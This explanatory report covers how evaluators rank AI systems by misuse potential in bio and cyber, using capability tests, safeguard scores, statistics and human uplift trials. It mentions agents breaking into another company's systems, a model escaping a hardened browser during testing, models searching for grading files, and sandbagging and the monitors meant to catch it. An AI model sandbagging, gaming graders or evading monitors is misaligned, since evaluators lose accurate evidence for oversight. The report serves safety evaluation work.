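# Ranking AI systems by misuse potential before harm has been documented

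## What a misuse ranking claims

The misuse potential of an AI system is how much it could help a person who intends harm, given its abilities, its safeguards and who can use it. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers try to compare systems by their misuse potential, usually before release. They focus on very large harms in a few fields, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what precautions a new model needs, sets the threshold at death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

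Evaluators rank AI systems by the factors that contribute to catastrophic misuse: what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and who can use it on what terms. They have no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to count, as insurers count car crashes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the ranking. OpenAI notes that strong safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar review, in which the company asks at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access.

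Ranking system A above system B means claiming that a malicious person would get further toward causing harm with A than an equally skilled one would with B. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies the person, the harm and the other tools that person could use.

### Who gains, and compared with what

A model is the trained program that produces answers. A system is the model together with its safeguards, its tools (such as web search or the ability to run code) and its terms of access, so a company can sell one model as several systems. Safeguards are measures that keep a model's abilities from malicious users. They include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, monitoring use and checking accounts. Many writers in the field use "model" for both the model and the system.

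Uplift is how much a system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If 10 in 100 people can complete a task with a search engine alone, and 15 in 100 can when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond that from existing tools, including other AI systems. The chatbot would add almost no marginal risk if anyone could already download an equally good one for free.

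The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. For its biological and chemical weapons threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a model that only matches its competitors can still count as dangerous. The fixed baseline is useful because, if each new model were allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases in a row could pass while the total danger grew substantially. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires of itself, though its model's assigned level stays the same. It may relax them only if it judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the other developer.

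A misuse ranking depends on the assumed user as much as on the baseline. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from a Washington think tank, describes the resources needed to reach a harmful outcome as a ladder. A novice, a trained expert and a state programme already have different rungs, and AI can supply only some of the missing ones. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges. Two models can therefore change places when the assumed user changes, which a single ranking for "malicious users" hides. For example, the model that helps novices most could be one that explains basic laboratory work patiently, while experts could get more help from one that is better at original design.

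### Scores without and with safeguards

Evaluators can test a model with its protections off or as customers receive it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that these tests measure different things and that companies should report both.

The score without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do if the protections failed or never applied. An attacker may find a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that defeats the safeguards), retrain the model through a service the company sells, or steal the model's parameters. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and alter its parameters. To get this score, the developer usually has to build a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

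The score with safeguards estimates what the same attacker would get from the product on offer. Bowen and colleagues treat both scores as lower bounds, because testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do and cannot have tried attacks that have yet to be invented. OpenAI also treats its capability test results as lower bounds, even though it runs the tests at the strongest settings, with the best supporting software available, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation.

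The entries below summarize what Bowen and colleagues conclude from each possible result. Comparing them makes the argument for publishing both scores easier to follow.

| | Consistently refuses harmful requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to offer online or as a download | Possibly safe to release, but a warning for the next, stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | Online access with restrictions; no release of parameters; protection against theft | No release until the safeguards improve |

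A model's score without safeguards doesn't show how well its safeguards work. If readers see only the score with safeguards, they can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that reliably refuses harmful requests. Relying only on the score with safeguards seems the more serious mistake, because a new jailbreak or theft of the model can suddenly remove those refusals.

Ranking models by ability and ranking them by refusals can produce opposite orders. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own tests. It reports that Astra is markedly better at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, which makes it the more dangerous of the two by ability. But Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol, so a ranking by refusals would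 list Sol as more dangerous. Which model would help an attacker more depends on how much a single success is worth and how many attempts he can make before OpenAI closes his account, and the refusal rates don't measure either.

A model that refuses a task can also appear unable to do it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused every one. Astra's score of zero reflects its safeguards and doesn't show whether it could have completed the tasks. It refused even though the testers had given it the settings of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* labels some of Astra's exploit-writing results as reflecting Daybreak Blue access rather than the default product.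 A score is hard to place in any ranking unless the developer says which version produced it.

In a 2025 survey of safety documents, Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and described the versions they tested vaguely. Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the most complete, with results for both versions. Publishing detailed results on weapons could help people who want to cause harm, so Bowen and colleagues propose giving the details to approved government bodies and telling the public at least which thresholds a model crossed.

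### Tiers, orders and quantities

Developers assign a model to a tier, or level, by comparing it with a written threshold. METR, which evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two tiers. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. The wording for biology shows how much a threshold has to specify, and Anthropic's policy, as it stood in METR's December 2025 comparison, set somewhat different thresholds.

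| Tier | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | An expert; or nobody, if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or carry out the whole production cycle of a regulated or new one |
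| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Develop such weapons with substantially greater capability |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High tier covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writes working exploits for them, all without human intervention. It is also Critical if it devises and executes a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

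OpenAI begins assigning a tier with automated tests, setting in advance the score that would indicate a model has crossed the threshold. Experts may then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and reaches a verdict through what the framework calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The group assesses safeguards separately from the tier and recommends whether to release the model with them, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. An OpenAI tier therefore describes only ability, the first of the three ingredients of misuse potential.

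A risk rating also compares a model with a threshold, not with other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing the specialist responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work and Sol to 1.5%. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and rated it Critical, the same rating as Astra, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. However, ETV Bharat reports that on a test of breaking into websites, GPT-6 Cyber had a recall score (roughly, the share of existing flaws that a model finds) of 40.3%, against 32% for Astra. Even a difference in rating does not settle which of two systems ranks higher. In its safety report on Astra, which is rated Critical, OpenAI (2026) calls it the most capable model it has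 ever broadly deployed.

Tiers with the same name at different companies are also hard to compare. In METR's excerpts, Microsoft's High tier includes meaningful help to an expert developing a novel weapon. OpenAI's High tier for biology mentions only novices and known threats, and its Critical tier covers an expert's novel weapon only if that weapon is highly dangerous. A single ranking based on these labels would reflect differences in the companies' definitions as much as differences in their models.

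An order lists AI systems from most to least dangerous but doesn't show how far apart they are. The first and second may be nearly equal, and the third far less dangerous. Developers use orders in what *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls relative capability assessments. If a new model consistently scores below one that the developer already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is acceptable too. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't work for a model that scores higher, because the higher score doesn't show how much more dangerous the model is.

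A measure of risk, such as the number of deaths expected in a year from a system's release, would show how far apart the systems are. Benchmark scores don't measure risk in this way. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test called ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, which OpenAI described as a relative improvement of 51%, but this doesn't imply 51% more harm. Some researchers combine the components of risk into formulas that produce an index or an estimate of risk, but these formulas rely on many assumptions.

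Coarse tiers also discard information that an ordering would keep. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its four-level scale because they had no effect on its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the lower levels had helped people think about how models differ, on a scale from no danger to Critical. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it updated in April 2026, instead added a new kind of level in some fields. Two tiers are enough to decide which precautions a company must take, but too few for comparing models.

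### Assignment by lack of evidence

Evaluators sometimes assign a system to a capability level because they cannot rule out that it has reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It made the designation firm on 1 September, after more tests. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

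The evidence about Astra changed between August and September, but its capabilities may well have stayed the same. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible rule for precautions, because a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary delay, but it is a weak basis for ranking models. The same label can cover a model that has demonstrated an ability and one whose testers ran out of time. An untested model has no label, which a careless reader may take to mean that its misuse potential is low.

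The thresholds can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its own AI agents broke into another AI company's systems. The September designation of Astra still used the two conditions from the 2025 version. If a revision changes them, a model rated Critical afterwards may not be comparable with Astra.

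### What would make a ranking trustworthy

Reliability, a term from measurement theory, helps in judging any misuse ranking. A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several runs with differently worded questions, because a model's answers vary from run to run and can depend on the wording. A reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high.

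Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. If a written virology test and a laboratory trial with novices rank five models in the same order, each result supports the other. The more the measures differ, the stronger the support. For relative assessments, the Forum favours tests that correlate strongly with general ability, and tests chosen this way will tend to agree even if none of them measures danger.

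Predictive validity is agreement between a measure and what later happens. A misuse ranking would have it if the systems ranked highest before release went on to give malicious users the most help. Nobody can check this directly for the most serious harms, so evaluators have to look at less serious misuse and at how deployed models behave.

The evidence for a ranking comes from tests of what a system can do, trials that measure how much people gain from using it, and red-team tests, in which testers try to get past its safeguards. Repeat tests after a model or its terms of access change, and records of actual misuse, give some indication of whether the order holds.

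## Capability tests

A capability test is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do in a dangerous field such as virology or hacking. Each task stands in for a single step on the way to harm, because evaluators can't let a model help someone release a real virus. For example, a question about a failed cell culture can represent the advice a novice would need when an experiment failed, and a simulated company network can replace a real one. A score is better evidence of misuse potential when the task closely resembles the real step. But realistic tasks are expensive to build and run, so evaluators tend to have many simple tasks and few realistic ones.

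### Question sets and written plans

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. The major developers share the test, so outsiders can use it to compare models from different companies. TakeOverBench, which tracks scores on its page *Biological weapons development*, says it chose the VCT over other biology tests for this reason.

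A question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would find the right combination about once in 16 tries with four statements, and about once in 1,000 with ten. A score of 50% is therefore much harder to reach than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. A model that classifies nine of ten statements correctly gets zero for the question, the same score as a model that gets all ten wrong.

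On SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test*, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their fields. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for GPT-5.5's successor. The scores for open-weight models come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developer Reflection compared its first model, Beam, with 12 others.

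| Who took the VCT | Edition | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | Original, with images | 22.1% |
| o3 | Original, with images | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original, with images | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Original, with images | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original, with images | about 54% |
| Experts | 2026 revision, text questions only | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 revision, text questions only | 50.5% |
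| Beam; DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 revision, text questions only | 52% |
| Inkling 1T | 2026 revision, text questions only | 55.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 revision, text questions only | 56.4% |

The open-weight models answered only the 107 text questions in a revised edition of the test. We can't tell from the table how Sol would have done on those questions, so we can't conclude that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than Sol.

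SecureBio also has three related question sets. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with the pathogens that worry biosecurity experts most, and World-Class Biology consists of questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, with written responses. Models rank differently on each set. Among Reflection's 13 models, Beam came first on the human pathogen test, joint third on the VCT and eighth on the other two. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by reporting only the tests on which it ranks low, though Reflection published all four results.

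The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 models. It keeps its questions private and has models answer in their own words. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes sets of more than 280 questions each in biology and chemistry. People with doctorates scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored about 1.6 times as high in biology. On the biology questions about troubleshooting, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 1.9 times as high.

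AISI also asks models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a grade below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI's staff had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that a good grade meant a workable plan. Without such a check, a high grade from a model doesn't establish that a protocol would work. This doubt applies to Reflection's grading of World-Class Biology, where the three graders, Kimi K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B and a version of GLM-5.2, were also among the models being compared.

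Questions and plans measure the advice a person could get, but not the person's manual skill, materials or patience. Only trials with people can measure how much the advice helps.

### Agents and simulated attacks

An agent is a model that can use software tools and act over many steps without a person guiding it. SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark tests agents on computer work that would precede a laboratory step, such as preparing a DNA design for a supplier, getting a sequence past the supplier's screening software, or programming a laboratory robot. In Reflection's runs of the DNA design task, a program checked every answer on four points and gave no partial credit. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts and ranked eleventh of 13, although it ranked first on the human pathogen questions. The task used only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA, so a pass doesn't prove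 the design would work.

In cybersecurity tests, a program can usually verify directly whether the model broke into the target. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks, in four tiers of difficulty, that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average scores on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

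AISI converts the results of its narrow tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so any errors in those estimates also affect the horizons.

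Narrow tasks don't show whether a model can use one success to reach the next. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to chain many actions together. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, The Decoder reports. The agent starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. The network is small, no defender responds, and the agent already has a foothold inside. A completed run is therefore much better evidence that a model could attack a poorly guarded company than that it could attack a bank with its own security team.

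Evaluators can count completed runs or completed steps. Counting steps is more precise because it separates a model that fails at step 31 from a less worrying one that fails at step 2. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The testing company Irregular uses more realistic conditions, with current software and devices that have no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite and Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate for Sol, which solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest group, Elite, which suggests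 that fully hardened targets were still beyond both.

### Six runs in ten against three

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to establish that Mythos is better at this kind of attack, let alone twice as good.

Suppose both models had the same chance of finishing a run, so that only luck determined how their 9 successes in 20 runs were split between them. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 runs succeed. Mythos gets six or more of the successes in 31,060 of these, and GPT-5.5 gets six or more in another 31,060. Luck alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in 62,120 of the 167,960 cases, or about 37% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.37 is the two-sided p-value,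 which counts uneven splits in either direction.

Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. Since GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, Mythos would have needed 9 successes to meet that threshold. If the success rates had stayed at 60% for Mythos and 30% for GPT-5.5, about 30 runs of each model would also have been enough.

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the models are equal. If we start by assuming that every possible success rate is equally likely for each model, the results make it about 90% likely that the newer Mythos has the higher rate. That seems a good enough reason to take more care with Mythos, but a poor basis for publishing a ranking.

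The other evidence is mixed. Mythos also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that GPT-5.5 had failed to complete. But on the narrow expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly above an earlier version of Mythos. That earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so the improvement between versions has the same p-value of 0.37. AISI treats the newer version as a notable jump in capability, and the first completion of Cooling Tower supports this. AISI's count for GPT-5.5 has also changed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the earlier figure, 2 of 10.

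Irregular's result for Astra and Sol is much firmer. If the two models had been equally likely to solve a challenge, a gap as large as 86 against 34 would have occurred by chance far less than once in a thousand times. The number of different tasks matters as well as the number of attempts. A hundred runs on The Last Ones would measure success on that network precisely, but they would not show whether the same model leads on other networks.

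### Comparison with a model already judged

In relative capability assessment, a developer accepts a new model because it scores below one already judged safe. This saves a lot of work, particularly for a company that releases several models a year. The inference holds only if the earlier judgement was right, the tests cover the abilities that matter for the harm in question, and the testers worked equally hard to elicit both models' full abilities. The new model's safeguards and terms of access must also be no looser. A smaller model with downloadable parameters could score below a larger one and still be more dangerous, because its developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it later.

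Evaluators also have to retest the old model alongside the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's graders, data and policies change. The same problem affects capability tests. In April, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World-Class Biology, but its later report put Sol's 68% only about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio may have tested a different version or scored refusals differently. Either way, a developer that used the April figure would overstate Sol's lead by about six points.

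The European Union has formalized this inference in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the developers of the most capable models. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if the model compares well with a "safe reference model".

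| Model | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Safe reference model | It was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company knows the model in detail, and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. |
| Similarly safe or safer model | It raises no materially different scenario of harm. Its scores on relevant light-weight tests are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin. No known difference in its design, abilities, safeguards or access would materially increase the risk. |

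A company that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk. In return, it must leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

The rule works best within a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the smaller two and rely on the comparison. Comparing with a competitor's model is much harder because the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including that model's parameters.

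The Code seems to guard fairly well against small increases that add up to a large one. A newer model can serve as a reference only after the full assessment, so a model that relied on the exemption apparently can't be the reference for the next one. The provision for models on the market before July 2025 is weaker, because a model can qualify by age instead of assessment unless there is some other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

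Reflection's assessment of Beam is a looser comparison. The company rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" because it found that Beam adds nothing material to what people can already do with other open-weight models. The assessment therefore addresses marginal risk and doesn't show that the other models are safe.

Beam also shows how hard the EU's condition on scores would be to apply. If Kimi K3 were the reference model, Beam would pass easily on molecular biology (48.5% against 59.3%) and World-Class Biology (37.9% against 47.9%). But Beam scored about 1.6 points higher than Kimi K3 on the VCT (fewer than two questions) and one point higher on the human pathogen test (a single question), so whether it passed overall would depend on what "negligible" means.

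A comparison can also fail because the test is too easy. Sol and Astra both already do well on Irregular's suite of short, well-defined tasks. Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100% in its simulated network attacks, and they scored 51% and 52% on evading detection. Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on FrontierCyber, but a developer that looked only at the suite might conclude that Astra was roughly as safe as Sol.

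### What moves a score when the model stays the same

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Two testers can run a model with the same weights and get scores that differ by ten points or more.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, can change how models rank. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as much compute as the ordinary one to reach a 25% success rate. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by less than three points, so a similar gain in score for Mythos alone would reverse their order. The same gain wouldn't bring GPT-5.4 level with GPT-5.5, which was 19 points ahead.

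Uneven elicitation can reverse the ranking of two generations of models. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the best supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. AISI found that the newest models with only basic software had historically failed to match the best-equipped models of the previous generation. If testers improve the setup for every model, most scores should rise, although some models will probably gain more than others. The EU's Code requires companies to elicit at least as well as the malicious users they are worried about. This is the right standard for estimating danger, but it can be hard to meet because nobody knows exactly what those users will try.

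Refusals can also change which model ranks higher. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 got 57.2% of the World-Class Biology questions it answered right, but it refused about 16% of the test. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 48%, below GPT-5.5's 53.2%. Leaving out refused questions is an imperfect solution, because the models are then scored on different questions. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of that test.

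The better solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio did this with Sol on the task of getting a DNA sequence past screening software. The version without refusals set a new record, while the safeguarded version refused the task outright. A model that refuses may still give some help. GPT-5.5 refused, wholly or in part, in 23% of its attempts at the same task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

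The computing budget matters because a model that can work for longer has more chances to find a solution. AISI measures budgets in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It allows 2.5 million tokens for each narrow cyber task, which makes results comparable over time. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million, and it thinks performance would improve further with more. A low limit understates every model's abilities, but because recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, it understates theirs most and can hide their lead over older models.

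Allowing repeated attempts is another way to use more computing power, and Reflection shows that it can change ranks considerably. On the screening task, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh of 13. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence, Beam scored 51.6% and rose to fifth. The best attempt is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can try again and recognise a good answer, while one who can't tell good answers from bad would get something closer to the average.

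A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have nearly reached this point on AISI's six longest narrow tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos completed all six in every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and it succeeded every time on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI says that success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate time horizons. Saturation brings scores so close together that chance determines which model ranks first, though it doesn't itself reverse a ranking. Scores can also cluster well below 100%. On the human pathogen test, where Beam ranked first with 61%, the top five models were within one percentage point of each other.

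Leaked questions raise scores without raising ability. The risk is especially high in cybersecurity, where people publish detailed accounts of old software flaws. This worry led OpenAI to retest Astra on recent flaws after it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI reports that Sol had scored 78.5% on the public version. Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Leakage may not account for the whole 61-point drop, since the new flaws may be harder to exploit.

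If every model has seen the same answers, leakage inflates all their scores, though not necessarily equally. It can reverse a ranking when one model has seen answers that another hasn't, which is a particular problem when comparing an old model with a newer one trained on more recent data. Leakage evidently didn't reverse the order of Astra and Sol, because Astra also led on the recent flaws.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Reflection's staff saw signs of this when they read records of the DNA design task. Beam and Inkling 1T searched their working environment for grading files and expected answers but found nothing useful, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often speculated about how the grader worked. GLM-5.2 hardly mentioned grading and got a perfect score, as did Inkling and DeepSeek. In this case, attention to the grader wasn't associated with higher or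 lower scores.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would be a more serious problem for a misuse ranking, because the most dangerous model could appear harmless. AISI has confirmed that models, including open-weight ones several generations behind the leaders, can sandbag subtly when testers instruct them to. It had not caught any model doing so spontaneously in its test runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can also underperform on instruction without the company's monitors detecting it. These experiments can't establish how many points sandbagging typically takes off a score, because the instruction largely determines how much a model underperforms.

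Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, could easily reverse a ranking because models may not all do it equally. It is hard to detect because a deliberate error can look exactly like an honest one. AISI tried monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning, and probes that check its internal activity for signs of deception. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model using tools for a more complex task.

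## Trials that measure how much people gain

Uplift trials measure how much people gain from a model in practice, by giving them a task and comparing those who have the model with those who don't. People can fail to benefit from a model's abilities if they ask poor questions, miss wrong answers or don't act on right ones.

### How a trial isolates the gain

Researchers first choose a harmless task that takes many of the same skills as the dangerous one, such as producing a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. They recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups, so that neither is likely to start with much more talent or experience. The control group gets ordinary internet access, so that researchers don't credit the model with help that a search engine could have given.

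The researchers also choose a primary outcome in advance, which is the one result they will judge the trial by. This prevents them from choosing it after they have seen the results. If a model gave no help and the trial compared 20 unrelated outcomes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05 by luck.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the gain "harmful capability uplift". It recommends a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's answer. Its main measure is the uplift ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, rather than the difference in percentage points.

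If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and so as a reason for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, one lucky success in the AI group would be enough to prompt that scrutiny.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had internet access. The researchers also gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety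 filters, and blocked AI tools for the other 76.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

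The primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them, which gives an uplift ratio of 0.79 and a difference of −1.4 percentage points. Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them.

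Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

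This analysis was chosen after the fact, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. But it uses much more information than a count of nine completions, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none. The trial is weaker evidence about a whole weapons project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous piece of work.

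### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain when novices worked only at a computer. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including SecureBio's virology and human pathogen tests, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

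Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and not. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or without. Alternating removes much of the difference in talent because it compares people with themselves, but it isn't random assignment. The larger weakness is that the results on written questions depend on only ten people.

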